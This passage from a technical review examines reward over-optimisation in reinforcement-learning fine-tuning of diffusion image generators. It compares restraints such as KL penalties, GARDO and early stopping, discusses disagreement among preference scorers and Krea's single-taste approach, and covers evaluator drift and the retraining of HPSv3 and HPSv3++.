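Human raters also clearly preferred GRPO-Guard's images when they compared 100 pairs each for GenEval and text rendering. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the method's effect, because the GRPO-Guard runs also used a lower learning rate (0.0001 instead of 0.0003 on Stable Diffusion 3.5) and a different clipping range. Still, in a separate test of the components, correcting the average of log ρ significantly reduced the decline, and evening out the spread reduced it further.

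In the PickScore row, ordinary training raised the held-out average by 16%, even though the faces in the images were nearly identical from one random seed to the next and the bodies had distorted proportions. The scorers in that average evidently did not penalise these faults enough to offset whatever else they favoured.

Yan and colleagues attribute over-optimisation to giving every denoising step the same final reward. Early on, the image is mostly noise, and a step's effect on the final score is hard to trace. Near the end, the composition is fixed, and further reward can only exaggerate details. They argue that using the same reward at such different stages encourages shortcuts.

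That explanation is only partly convincing. In a policy-gradient method such as DDPO, the final score equals the total reward still to come at every step, so multiplying each step's update by it gives the right gradient on average. Using the same score at every step makes the estimate noisy, particularly for the early steps, but does not change the objective. Even with perfect credit for each step, the optimum would still be an image that the reward model overrates.

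The SGPO method gives each stage its own reward. It rewards the early stage for moving away from the initial noise. In the middle stage, it applies the preference reward, plus a bonus for changes that bring the predicted image closer to the prompt. It penalises the late stage for departing from the base model's image for the same prompt, so SGPO also restrains the generator directly.

With PickScore as the reward, the full method reached a score of 22.2 in 6.59 hours, while ordinary training took 10.41. Its Inception Score, a measure of variety, was also higher, at 23.92 compared with 21.91. A version that used a single exploration reward throughout fell between the two, taking 8.02 hours with an Inception Score of 22.59. Part of the gain therefore comes from the exploration bonus, and distinguishing the stages adds to it. Some decline still appeared once the aesthetic score passed about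 7.

Work from 2024 on a method called TDPO had already blamed a mismatch between one final reward and a process with many steps, which it described as ignoring diffusion's inductive bias. It also pointed to primacy bias, the tendency of a network to overfit to its earliest training experience. TDPO estimates a reward for each step with an auxiliary network, and a variant periodically resets that network's most active neurons. The diagnosis has not led to a reliable cure. In Yan and colleagues' comparison at matched aesthetic scores, TDPO came last on eight of the 12 other measures. (They were testing a rival to their own method.)

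Neupane and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that a late step can hardly change the finished picture, so training only the late steps has to distort them severely to earn the same reward. This fits the human test in which FLUX showed the most signs of hacking when only its late steps were trained. They also argue that changing every step narrows the generator's range of outputs more than changing a few. In their experiments, DDPO kept more variety at a similar reward when it updated any five of the 20 steps instead of all of them.

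They then measured the squeezing as the logarithm of the factor by which denoising expands or contracts a small region of noise. It was −27,568 when training updated all the steps and −25,963 when it updated a few. The gap of 1,605 has a standard error of 437, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The two generators were matched on training computation rather than on reward, so some of the gap may be only because one had changed less.

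iADD begins with five timesteps and adds more in stages. While generating training images, it drops unpromising partial images and branches from promising ones. iADD takes 7.43 GPU hours to reach a reward that DDPO reaches in 2.55.

### Stopping early

In the invented example, stopping at s = 1 gives the best possible result, but choosing that point requires the quality column of the table, which a real training run does not have. ReFL and LeapAlign have the same difficulty, because they ignore an image once its reward passes a threshold that somebody has to choose.

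The right number of training steps depends on the reward. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, 480 steps of training on text rendering lowered the held-out average to 0.88, while 1,020 steps on PickScore raised it to 1.16. They mention early stopping as a safeguard and warn that it can leave a generator undertrained, but they do not test it.

Yan and colleagues' comparison is close to a test because they stopped every method at an aesthetic score of about 6.0. That is a modest gain over the untrained Stable Diffusion 1.5, which scored 5.51 on a scale that ends at 10. By then, DDPO was already worse than the untrained generator on all ten other measures with scores for both. Its PickScore had fallen from 21.29 to 20.99 and its Inception Score from 30.31 to 26.17.

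Stopping at 5.7 would presumably have done less damage, but also brought less improvement. With a reward as narrow as the aesthetic predictor, there may be no period in which everything improves, in which case stopping early only limits the loss. Early stopping works better when the reward and quality rise together for a while, as they do in the invented example.

### The KL penalty

A KL penalty restrains training without ending it. Suppose that in the invented example the generator pays β(s − 0.5)² for moving away from its starting point. Training then settles where s − β(s − 0.5)² is highest, at

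s = 0.5 + 1/(2β)

With β = 1, training stops at s = 1, where quality peaks. With β = 0.5 it continues to 1.5, where quality is no better than at the start, and with β = 2 it stops short of the peak, at 0.75. The right β depends on where quality peaks, as the right stopping time does, and also on the starting point. If the base model is already at s = 1 and the penalty is measured from there, training with β = 1 moves it to 1.5, and the pictures get worse throughout training.

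For real generators the exact optimum has a simple form, which He and colleagues use to explain both the value and the limits of the penalty:

p(x) ∝ p_ref(x) · exp(R(x)/β)

The trained generator should produce each image as often as the reference does, times a factor that grows with the image's reward R. Suppose the reference produces two images equally often, but the worse one scores 0.1 higher. The optimal generator then produces the worse image 148 times as often as the better one when β = 0.02, and 2.7 times as often when β = 0.1. A stronger penalty brings the ratio closer to 1, but no penalty of this kind can make the better image more frequent.

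The penalty nevertheless has a large measured effect. He et al. trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval for 2,000 steps. The runs in the second and third rows below differ only in the penalty, and neither used division by the standard deviation. Diversity is the average distance between images generated from the same prompt, measured using features from the vision network DINOv3.

| Training | GenEval (reward) | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
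|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.94 | 22.06 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.81 | 22.5 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO, without diversity term | 0.95 | 22.1 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

The penalty prevented nearly all the visible harm. It also left the generator 13 points lower on GenEval, so the images may have stayed good partly because training had not progressed as far.

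Runs with a different algorithm, DiffusionNFT, help to separate the two explanations. Without a penalty, 400 steps raised GenEval to 0.94 and lowered HPSv3 to 5.66. With β = 0.04, GenEval rose from 0.72 at 400 steps to 0.90 at 1,200, while HPSv3 fell from 11.51 to 10.04 and PickScore from 22.54 to 21.96. The penalised generator was still getting worse with further training, so part of the protection was delay. Delay doesn't explain all of it, because at nearly the same GenEval score the penalised run's HPSv3 was still far above the unpenalised run's. The penalty was less effective at preserving diversity, which fell from 21.84 before training to 13.70 at the end.

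Results are less encouraging when the aesthetic predictor is the reward. Yan and colleagues' comparison also included DPOK, the early algorithm with a KL penalty. At about the same aesthetic score, DPOK did better than DDPO on 11 of the 12 other measures. The two algorithms are similar apart from the penalty, so this is fair evidence that the penalty helps. But the generator trained with DPOK was still worse than it had been before reward training on all ten measures that allow the comparison.

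Neupane and colleagues added a KL penalty to other methods, with CLIPScore, a measure of prompt match, as the reward. At equal variety, DPOK scored 0.358, a penalised version of the earlier method B²-DiffuRL scored 0.365, and a penalised iADD scored 0.380. The choice of timesteps and training images therefore still affected the score when the penalty was used. They report that iADD does better without the penalty, but their table for this comparison omits that version. Elsewhere they give 0.383 for unpenalised iADD on prompts about animals, but possibly at a different point in training, so it is unclear how much the penalty reduces performance.

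Data-regularised training (DDRL) ties the generator to a set of real or selected images, instead of to an older copy of itself, by keeping the ordinary diffusion training loss on those images alongside the reward. A KL penalty in GRPO is calculated on pictures the generator has just made, and if these have drifted far from anything the base model handles well, the base model's predictions are a poor standard for them. The diffusion loss avoids this problem because its images do not drift. It also discourages the generator from dropping whole kinds of picture, since every image in the set still contributes to the loss. However, the developer has to find images that already look right, because a set of dull photographs would hold the generator back much as a dull base model does.

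### Penalising only the suspicious images

If only some images have misleading scores, penalising all of them is unnecessary. GARDO applies the KL penalty to roughly the most suspicious tenth of each batch. It finds these images by comparing their rank on the training reward with their average rank on two other scorers, the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. An image that scores higher than 95% of the batch on the training reward, but higher than only 30% and 40% on the other two, gets a suspicion score of 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.60. The share of penalised images rises or falls slightly with the average suspicion score.

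GARDO also replaces the reference with a recent copy of the generator, either when the KL divergence passes a small threshold or after 100 training steps, so that an outdated reference doesn't hold back a generator that has improved. Used alone, this would be dangerous because the generator could keep moving further from where it started. In the invented example with β = 1, a new reference at each stopping point would let it go from 0.5 to 1, then to 1.5, then to 2. The selective penalty has to prevent that, but He and colleagues do not report separate results for the penalty and the reference replacement.

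The last component deals with near-identical images. GARDO multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance to its nearest neighbour in the group, so of two equally good images, the one that resembles the others less gets the larger advantage. It leaves negative advantages unchanged, so a bad image gains nothing from being unusual.

GARDO matched the unpenalised run's 0.95 on GenEval with far less damage, as the table shows. Some of the other evidence for it is weaker because it relies on measures that were also used in training. The GARDO paper counts the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward among the "unseen" measures, although both help decide which images to penalise. The diversity figure comes from the same DINOv3 features that the diversity term uses. On PickScore and HPSv3, the two preference scorers not used in training, GARDO finished slightly below the untrained generator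 and further below the run with an ordinary penalty. It is still a better compromise than the ordinary penalty because it learned the task, but it did not prevent all the damage.

Scores on other measures also keep falling as training continues. On text rendering, GARDO's accuracy rose from 0.92 after 600 steps to 0.96 after 1,400, while its HPSv3 score fell from 9.75 to 9.51 and its GenEval score from 0.65 to 0.60.

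Most of these tests used rewards for text or object placement, which barely measure beauty, so an aesthetic scorer can easily flag an image with perfect lettering and a ruined background. When the training reward is a preference scorer, the other scorers may share its biases, and an over-saturated image may score highly on all three. He et al. did train FLUX.1-dev against HPSv2, and report that GARDO did better on held-out scores and avoided the needless detail that Flow-GRPO added. This is the most relevant result for aesthetic training, but it includes no human ratings.

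### Does a restraint also prevent useful learning?

The main objection to penalising the generator for moving away from the base model is that the penalty cannot distinguish exploitation from improvement, since both involve moving away. Counting tasks give the clearest evidence for this objection, because the right answer is known and a higher reward is mostly real progress. He et al. trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to draw between one and nine objects, then tested it on prompts for ten.

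| Training | Accuracy, 1–9 objects | Accuracy, 10 objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 1% |
| GRPO, β = 0.04 | 41% | 9% |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 56% | 27% |
| GRPO, no penalty | 77% | 28% |
| GARDO | 77% | 38% |

With the stronger penalty, the generator lost almost half of the accuracy it could have reached on the trained task and most of its ability to generalise beyond that task. The weaker penalty also slowed learning on the trained task, but the generator did as well on ten objects as it did with no penalty. The objection is therefore right about strong penalties but overstated for weak ones, at least over 2,000 steps.

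Too little exploration can also cause a kind of reward hacking. In *DiffExp*, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DDPO on the prompt "a dolphin riding a bike", using ImageReward as the reward. The generator never produced a bicycle during training, so there was no success to reinforce. The images differed only in style, so training changed the style instead of adding the bicycle.

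Chae and colleagues widen the search by setting prompt guidance very low for the first part of denoising, which makes the compositions more varied, and then returning it to normal. They also give extra weight to a randomly chosen word, so that some attempts emphasise the bicycle. With this method, they needed about 20% fewer samples to reach a given reward. When they trained against the aesthetic predictor or PickScore, the method also led to higher scores on ImageReward, which was not used in those runs. By contrast, when the base model omits the bicycle, a penalty for moving away from that model discourages the generator from including one.

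The less the developer trusts the reward, the stronger the penalty should therefore be. The penalty can be weak when the reward comes from a program that counts objects, provided that something else preserves the look of the pictures. A learned scorer for beauty needs a stronger penalty, but the generator then learns less from the scorer's correct judgments.

### The scorer stays wrong

None of these restraints corrects the scorer's errors. Wang and colleagues concede that GRPO-Guard repairs the clipping but cannot remove hacking that comes from the reward model's flaws. Early stopping, the KL penalty, GARDO, DDRL and iADD have the same limitation, because they change only how far the generator moves, which images it learns from or which steps it changes.

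In an example Neupane and colleagues give from their own reward, CLIP may give a high score to a picture of cooked chicken next to a chessboard for the prompt "chicken playing chess". A penalty can make that picture rarer if the base model seldom produces it, and a diversity term can make the cooked-chicken pictures differ from one another. But neither lowers the picture's score below that of a live chicken moving a pawn. To correct the scores, someone has to train the scorer on both pictures with the right one labelled, just as the invented saturation scorer needs labelled images with saturations between 1 and 2.

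## Why is one fixed score for beauty or photorealism hard to get right?

Beauty and realism are harder to judge than whether a picture matches its prompt. Anyone can tell which of two pictures matches "chicken playing chess", but people disagree about which picture looks better, and one person may want very different things from a photograph and a cartoon. A reward model trained on such choices still has to give each picture a single score.

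### How far people agree

Shen and colleagues quote annotator agreement rates of 65.7% for ImageReward's test set and 59.7% for HPDv2, the dataset used to train HPSv2, compared with the 50% expected if annotators chose at random.

Low agreement limits how accurate a scorer can be. Suppose that agreement means the chance that two randomly chosen annotators pick the same image, and that in every pair a share p of people prefer the more popular one. Then

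agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

An agreement rate of 65.7% implies that a single annotator picks the more popular image about 78% of the time (p ≈ 0.78), and a rate of 59.7% implies about 72% (p ≈ 0.72). Even a perfect scorer, which always picks the more popular image, would match a single annotator's label only that often, regardless of how much data it was trained on.

In practice some pairs are nearly unanimous and others are close to a coin flip. If everyone agreed on some pairs and split evenly on all the others, the limits would fall to 65.7% and 59.7%. So the limit for HPDv2 lies somewhere between about 60% and 72%, and a scorer that reaches 68% on single labels of this kind may have little left to learn. (Labels that combine several people's votes allow higher accuracy.)

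Averaging many labels cancels out the errors annotators make when they waver between two similar images, but it does not remove stable differences in taste. Krea, a company that makes image-generation tools, gives an example in its report on the generator FLUX.1 Krea, quoted in the blog post *the rise of opinionated models* (2025). One user loves high-fashion photography and another loves minimalist drawings. Krea argues that merging their preferences produces a target that favours neither style strongly enough to please either user.

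In an invented example, annotators compare a fashion photograph, a minimalist drawing and a compromise between the two. Photography lovers rank the photograph first, the compromise second and the drawing last, and drawing lovers rank them in reverse. If the two groups are the same size, every pair splits 50–50, and a Bradley–Terry reward model gives all three images equal scores. If 60% of the annotators love photography, every pair splits 60–40 and the photograph gets the highest score. A generator that maximises this score produces fashion photographs for everyone, including the 40% who like them least. Pooling preferences can therefore impose the larger group's taste on everyone else instead of producing a bland average.

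*The Algorithmic Gaze* (2026) examines whose taste the LAION aesthetic predictor encodes. Among other things, it audits a dataset of about 1.2 billion images that the predictor selected from LAION-5B. The predictor disproportionately kept images whose captions mention women and dropped images whose captions mention men or LGBTQ+ people. It never receives the captions, so its scores must depend on something in the images.

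### What the request changes

Visible pores, uneven light and a little film grain can make a portrait look like a photograph, but they are faults in a flat-coloured cartoon. A realism score therefore has to depend on the prompt, and many prompts don't specify a style. For example, "a dog on a beach" could be a request for a photograph or a cartoon.

Even in photography, a technical flaw is sometimes intentional. The later *Krea 2 Technical Report*, by Lee, Millon and colleagues, warns that a filter for training data may reject a blurry image even though motion blur or softness can be a deliberate artistic choice. A scorer that isn't given the prompt cannot distinguish a racing car blurred on purpose from a badly focused one.

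A general preference label records one choice between two images that may differ in pose, lighting, composition and texture all at once, so it gives little information about which difference mattered. Suppose most of the grainy images in a dataset also have malformed hands. Annotators reject them because of the hands, but the scorer can learn to mark down grain as well. Separating the two would require collecting pairs that differ only in grain and telling the annotators what kind of picture the user wanted.

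Many scorers also receive too few pixels to judge fine texture. *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025), a blogger's summary of Krea's account, reports that common scorers are often fine-tuned from low-resolution versions of CLIP. CLIP's usual input is 224 pixels on each side. Shrinking a square image from 1,024 pixels on each side to that size merges roughly 21 pixels into one. Random grain that varies from pixel to pixel loses almost four-fifths of its strength, so the scorer's input can be much the same for skin with a natural texture and skin with none.

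### When extra detail lowers the score

A short prompt also leaves out most of what a good picture contains. In ordinary reward models, according to Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, this produces a bias against rich images. They approximate CLIP's similarity score as

CLIP(image, text) ≈ I(shared) / √(I(text) · I(image))

where I stands for an amount of information. Suppose a prompt contains 4 units of information and the picture shows all of them. If the whole picture contains 9 units, the score is 4/√36 ≈ 0.67. If the picture gains a detailed background and now contains 16 units, the score falls to 4/√64 = 0.5, although it still shows everything the user requested. Ba and colleagues give no derivation of this approximation, so the case for it rests on their experiments.

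In the most direct of these, they took 800 short prompts and had a language model expand each one with details of style and subject. Six generators then produced images from both versions. Average scores from ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 were lower for the expanded prompts with all six generators, while the aesthetic predictor, which ignores the prompt, gave higher scores. Three of the six show the range:

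| Generator | ImageReward, short → expanded | PickScore, short → expanded | Aesthetic predictor, short → expanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.188 → −0.078 | 20.69 → 20.40 | 5.88 → 6.17 |
| SDXL | 0.719 → 0.687 | 21.85 → 21.79 | 6.45 → 6.86 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.982 → 0.967 | 22.02 → 21.90 | 6.64 → 6.85 |

The drops are consistent but mostly small, and Ba and colleagues report no human ratings for this comparison. They assume that people prefer the richer images. The aesthetic predictor also scores those images higher, but this is weak support because the predictor has its own biases.

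Ba and colleagues built a dataset called Pick-High to correct the scorers. They started with 360,000 short prompts from Pick-a-Pic, the collection of human choices behind PickScore. Each prompt already had a preferred and a rejected image. They expanded the prompts with two language models, generated a third image for each with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, and ranked it above the other two without having annotators compare the three. Experts checked 1,000 of the items and found that 95% of the images met the requirements.

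They trained two scorers on these triplets. The first, ICT (image-contained text), measures whether the picture includes what the prompt requests, and its training labels for the two older images come from a capped CLIP score:

label = min(CLIP score / θ, 1)

The label is 1 once the CLIP score reaches the threshold θ, and a higher CLIP score doesn't raise it further. The third image gets a label of 1 whatever its CLIP score, so extra detail doesn't lower its label. The second scorer, HP (high preference), sees only the image and learns to rank the third image above the preferred one and the preferred one above the rejected one. The combined reward is the product of the two scores, so it is low if either score is low.

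Ba and colleagues report an average accuracy of 88.8% for the combined scorer, about ten points above PickScore. The breakdown is less flattering.

| Scorer | Human-preferred over rejected | Expanded-prompt over human-preferred | Expanded-prompt over rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 64.6% | 58.0% | 68.8% |
| HPSv2 | 67.0% | 71.6% | 80.0% |
| PickScore | 74.8% | 75.4% | 86.9% |
| ICT and HP combined | 66.4% | 100% | 100% |

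Only the first column measures agreement with human choices, and there the new scorer is 8.4 points worse than PickScore. Its whole advantage comes from the other two columns, where Ba and colleagues assigned the correct order. A scorer could get 100% on those by learning to recognise images made by Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large from long prompts.

PickScore gives slightly lower scores to more detailed images when both images come from the same generator, but a better generator can easily make up for that. This may explain why PickScore also ranked the expanded-prompt image first in three-quarters of the pairs in the middle column, where the older images mostly came from weaker generators.

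The strongest evidence for the new scorers is a human test of generators trained on them. Ba and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo by direct reward backpropagation, then had ten annotators compare images for 300 prompts on how well they expressed the prompt and how appealing they looked. The version trained on HP alone won 70.9% of its comparisons with the untrained generator. The version trained on the combined score won 67.3% of its comparisons with the untrained generator and 71.4% against a version trained on PickScore. The new rewards therefore improved the images for these annotators, even though the scorers predict the choices in Pick-a-Pic less accurately.

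But their idea of quality is a matter of taste. One of their expanded prompts asks for an "exquisite gradient background" and "cinematic post-processing", both of which someone who wants a plain snapshot would consider defects.

### The "AI look" and a chosen taste

Krea built FLUX.1 Krea with Black Forest Labs, the developer of FLUX, to avoid that kind of polish, and the two companies released it in July 2025. Krea objects to what people call the AI look: waxy skin, bright and even light, heavily blurred backgrounds and bland composition.

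Krea blames developers' focus on measurable skills, such as counting objects and spelling words correctly, and their neglect of the messier look and wider range of styles of early generators. It also blames their reliance on the same few aesthetic scorers. *The rise of opinionated models* quotes Krea describing the LAION predictor as highly biased towards women, blurry backgrounds, soft textures and bright images. The audit of LAION's captions independently supports the claim about women.

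This bias can affect a generator before reward training begins, because developers also use the predictor to choose training images. If a filter keeps soft portraits and discards harshly lit street scenes, the base model trains on fewer street scenes. Reward training with a better reward model may then have little to reinforce. Krea still considers such scorers useful for removing bad images.

Krea's solution was to choose one taste and train its model towards it. Krea accepts that large and varied preference data helps where there is a right answer, as with anatomy, lettering and following the prompt, but it considers mixing tastes "almost adversarial" for aesthetics. LoraAI's *BFL & Krea Release Major Open-Source Image Model Focused on Ultra-Realistic Details*, a vendor's summary of the report, describes the procedure. Krea started from an early FLUX model that did not yet have the AI look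 and fine-tuned it on hand-picked images. It then trained the model on preferences, often in several rounds, using annotators who knew the current version's weaknesses. The whole process used fewer than a million examples.

According to the release announcement, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, the model outperformed earlier open models in human preference assessments and matched the company's closed model FLUX1.1 [pro]. That shows the training method works, but not which part of it matters, because Krea combined an unusual starting model, hand-picked images and annotators who shared one taste. A fair test of the shared taste would train two copies of one model on equal amounts of data, one with pooled labels and the other with labels reflecting a single taste.

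An informal comparison in *the rise of opinionated models* shows how easy it is to confuse taste with prompt-following. The blogger had a language model describe a photograph of him and gave the description to FLUX.1 Krea and to OpenAI's generator. He criticised OpenAI's image for shiny skin and excessive background blur, but the description had asked for a shallow depth of field and "a soft bokeh effect", which means a blurred background. In another test, based on a photograph of a cat, he judged taste and prompt-following separately, calling OpenAI's image the more correct one but much preferring Krea's.

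Choosing one taste solves the problem of conflicting labels, but only for users who share that taste. Krea later moved away from a single house style. Lee and colleagues present Krea 2 as a tool for exploring many styles, and criticise generators that offer one polished default. Users can steer Krea 2 with reference images, and a separate language model turns short prompts into more specific visual directions.

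### Leaving the trade-off to the user

A generator can also learn several trade-offs and let the user pick one. The usual way to train on two rewards is to add them with fixed weights, for example 70% photorealism and 30% sketch. Every user then gets the same balance, and changing it requires retraining. *ParetoSlider* (Golan, Finkelson and colleagues, 2026) instead makes the weights an input to the generator, alongside the prompt.

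During training, the method draws random weights for each group of images, so the generator trains on goals ranging from pure photograph to pure sketch. Separate scorers rate each image for each goal. The method converts each goal's scores into advantages within the group, computes a DiffusionNFT loss for each goal, and combines the losses using the weights. After training, the user sets the weights with a slider.

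The order of these operations matters because scorers use different scales. For example, a photographic image might have a PickScore of 22.4 and a sketch score of 0.1, while a drawing has 22.0 and 0.9. Adding the raw scores with equal weights gives 22.5 for the photograph and 22.9 for the drawing, so the drawing wins only because sketch scores vary more. If the method normalises each score before adding, each image gets +1 for one goal and −1 for the other, and the two images tie.

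In their main experiment, Golan and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on two rewards, one for photorealism and one for sketches. The photorealism reward was PickScore, with each prompt rewritten to begin "A photorealistic, high quality, 4K, camera-captured snapshot of". The sketch reward combined a style classifier with measurements of lines and edges. They judged the results with other scorers, CLIPScore for photorealism and a vision-language model for sketches. Their single generator offered a better trade-off than the alternatives they tested at every setting of the slider. Separate generators trained with fixed reward weights tended to collapse towards the dominant reward, and rewriting the prompt to ask for more or less realism gave only three coarse settings.

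The evaluation is less independent for photographs than for sketches, because PickScore is a fine-tuned CLIP model and both photorealism scores used the same added phrase. A more basic limitation is that the slider changes only how much weight a reward gets, not which qualities it favours. If PickScore scores smooth skin highly when the prompt includes the word "photorealistic", moving the slider towards photorealism will make skin smoother. A user who wants harsh flash and visible grain needs someone to build a reward for those qualities.

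### The case for pooled preferences

Pooled preference data still has some use. An agreement rate of 60% or 66% is low but above chance, so people share some preferences. Collecting several votes makes these easier to detect. If 72% of people prefer the more popular image in each pair, the majority among five annotators picks that image about 86% of the time.

Pooled data may also contain more information about realism than ordinary training extracts from it. Shen and colleagues used HPSv2.1, a scorer trained on pooled preferences, as the reward in several methods of training FLUX.1-dev. Annotators rated 8.2% of the original generator's images excellent for realism. Training with DanceGRPO lowered this to 5.3%, while Shen and colleagues' own method, which uses added words to control what the scorer rewards, raised it to 38.9%. Both methods used the same scorer weights. This is good evidence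 against discarding pooled scorers, although a person still had to choose realism as the goal.

Developers also need a common standard for comparing generators. If each company used only a scorer fitted to its own taste, each could claim to make the best pictures. Even the companies that criticise average taste appeal to it when they advertise. Black Forest Labs cites human preference assessments for FLUX.1 Krea, and Lee and colleagues cite Krea 2's top-ten place on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, which ranks generators by people's votes between pairs of images.

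A shared standard for comparison does not have to be the training target, however. A generator can win a majority of votes while a large minority dislikes its style, and further training towards the same votes does not reward it for pleasing that minority. Krea 2's developers used aesthetic scores to remove extremely poor images from the training data, but never to favour the highest-scoring ones. This requires much less agreement, because two people who disagree about which of two good photographs is better will usually both reject a corrupted one.

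## Why do reward models fall behind the generators they score, and how are they retrained?

A reward model that suits its developer's taste can still rank images badly two years later because the images it has to score have changed. Researchers call this drift, which is slightly misleading because the model's weights stay the same.

The images a reward model scores change for two reasons. Newer generators make pictures unlike those in the reward model's training data, a shift that takes months or years. A generator in reward training also moves away from its own earlier output, which can happen within a training run of a few hours.

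A change in what developers want is a separate problem. If a company used to want glossy illustrations and now wants plain snapshots, its old labels are wrong even for the old images. Labelling new images under the old instructions would not help.

### Three years with the same evaluator

The clearest measurements of drift come from GenEval, which is an object-and-position benchmark, not a reward model. It has judged images with the same object detector and the same CLIP model since 2023. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) had three people judge every one of 553 images from each of eight generators released between 2022 and 2025. The last column below was calculated for this report and gives the score from a hypothetical evaluator that always misjudges about 20% of the correct images and 20% of the incorrect ones.

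| Generator | Correct, according to people | Correct, according to GenEval | Imaginary evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 42.5% | 44.8% | 45.5% |
| SDXL | 56.6% | 53.5% | 54.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 75.2% | 69.8% | 65.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 77.0% | 69.6% | 66.2% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 73.1% | 62.9% | 63.9% |
| Bagel | 87.7% | 78.8% | 72.6% |
| Qwen-Image | 92.4% | 81.4% | 75.4% |
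| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 93.1% | 75.4% | 75.9% |

GenEval slightly overrates the oldest generator and underrates Gemini by 17.7 points. Kamath and colleagues conclude that the evaluator has drifted from human judgement. But the gap also widens for the imaginary evaluator, whose error rate never changes, because a better generator gives it more correct images to wrongly reject. So the same evaluator can be good enough for a weak generator and too inaccurate for a strong one.

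The ranking of the generators is better evidence that GenEval's error rates depend on which generator made the images. People scored Gemini 5.4 points above Bagel, but GenEval scored it 3.4 points below, and constant error rates cannot reverse a ranking. The detector's training data may be part of the reason. Its training photographs usually show dining tables from above, surrounded by chairs or people, so it can miss a correctly drawn table on its own.

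*EPIC* (2026), which presents a method for making generators follow complicated prompts, includes a smaller audit of GenEval. GPT-5.5 examined 227 of the method's images that GenEval had marked wrong and judged 190 (83.7%) correct. It did not examine the images that GenEval had accepted, so the audit does not measure how often GenEval accepts incorrect images.

### New labels or a new network?

Researchers have retrained the Human Preference Score several times. HPSv2 was trained on HPDv2, a dataset of 798,000 human choices whose newest image generator was Stable Diffusion 2.0. For HPSv3, Ma and colleagues built HPDv3, which has 1.08 million images and 1.17 million comparisons. It adds images from newer generators, including FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3, and 331,955 images from Midjourney, a commercial generator whose users had already picked their favourites.

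Ma and colleagues also added 57,759 real photographs. A vision-language model captioned each photograph, and several generators produced competing images from the caption. The photographs are meant to give the scorer examples of higher quality than the generators could produce, which should also help it score images from better generators later. However, Ma and colleagues chose the photographs with their own aesthetic predictor, so that predictor's scores influenced which photographs counted as high quality.

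Older scorers did much worse on the new test set, HPDv3, than on HPDv2. HPSv2's agreement with human choices fell from 83.3% to 65.3%, and PickScore's fell from 79.8% to 65.6%. Part of the drop must come from HPDv3 being a harder test, because HPSv3's agreement also fell, from 85.4% to 76.9%, even though it was trained on the new data.

Ma and colleagues ran two further experiments that help separate the effect of the data from that of the network. They trained a CLIP scorer on the new data, and a scorer based on Qwen2-VL, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, on the old data. The table gives accuracy on the HPDv3 test set.

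| Network | Trained on HPDv2 | Trained on the HPSv3 data |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 65.3% (HPSv2) | 63.5% |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters | 66.6% | 76.9% (HPSv3) |

Neither change achieved much alone. A team that collects a million new labels and retrains its old CLIP scorer may gain nothing, though the comparison is imperfect because HPSv2's training recipe differed in other ways. A Qwen2-VL with 2 billion parameters also reached only 66.3% with the new data. HPSv3 predicts a mean and a spread for each image's score so that training can account for doubtful labels, but this added only 0.6 points.

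An outdated scorer can still be useful for coarse comparisons. When Ma and colleagues ranked 11 generators, HPSv2's ranking correlated at 0.87 with the human ranking, compared with 0.94 for HPSv3's. But HPSv2 gave Playground v2.5, Infinity and FLUX.1-dev the same score. Reward training compares images from a single generator, so it needs finer distinctions.

### HPSv3++ and its new preference pairs

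*HPSv3++* (June 2026) tries to handle both newer generators and changes during training. Its developers started with about 185,000 prompts and had Qwen-Image, a strong generator missing from HPSv3's data, produce six images for each, or more than 1.1 million in total. For each prompt, annotators chose the best and worst image twice, once for how well it followed the text and once for aesthetic quality. Each best-and-worst choice produced one preference pair, and the developers dropped groups whose images annotators could not tell apart.

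Taking both images from the same generator is an improvement, because when a pair comes from two generators of different strength, a scorer can often pick the winner by recognising which generator made it. That doesn't help in GRPO, where every image in a group comes from the same generator. However, the best and worst of six images are the easiest pair to rank, and GRPO also needs scores for the four in between.

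The developers then cleaned the labels by discarding any pair for which the outputs of both HPSv3 and another model, Qwen3-VL-32B, contradicted the annotators' label. They also removed bad prompts and duplicates. Together, these steps reduced the aesthetic pairs from about 164,000 to 117,000 and the text-following pairs from 145,000 to 95,000, leaving 212,000 in total.

This check may discard some of the most valuable labels, those where people disagree with the old scorer. It can also inflate the old scorer's accuracy in later tests. Suppose HPSv3 matches people's choices on 65 of 100 pairs, and Qwen3-VL also gets 15 of the other 35 wrong. Discarding those 15 raises HPSv3's accuracy from 65% to 76% (65 of 85), even though HPSv3 has not improved.

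The instructions to annotators changed too. HPSv3's annotators weighed fine detail, artistry and aesthetics together, while HPSv3++'s annotators marked down over-smoothed skin, meaningless detail and obvious signs of AI generation. HPSv3's errors on the new pairs may therefore be partly due to the change in instructions.

### Learning new preferences without forgetting old ones

A network that trains only on new pairs tends to lose what it learned from the old ones. In the first of two training stages, HPSv3++ limits this with orthogonal gradient descent. Each step uses one batch of new pairs and one batch of old pairs from HPDv3, and calculates a gradient for each, g_new and g_ref. A small step of size η along −g_new changes the loss on the old batch by roughly

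−η · (g_new · g_ref)

If the product g_new · g_ref is positive, the step also reduces the old loss, and training uses g_new unchanged. If the product is negative, the step would raise the old loss, so training replaces g_new with

g_proj = g_new − (g_new · g_ref / ‖g_ref‖²) · g_ref

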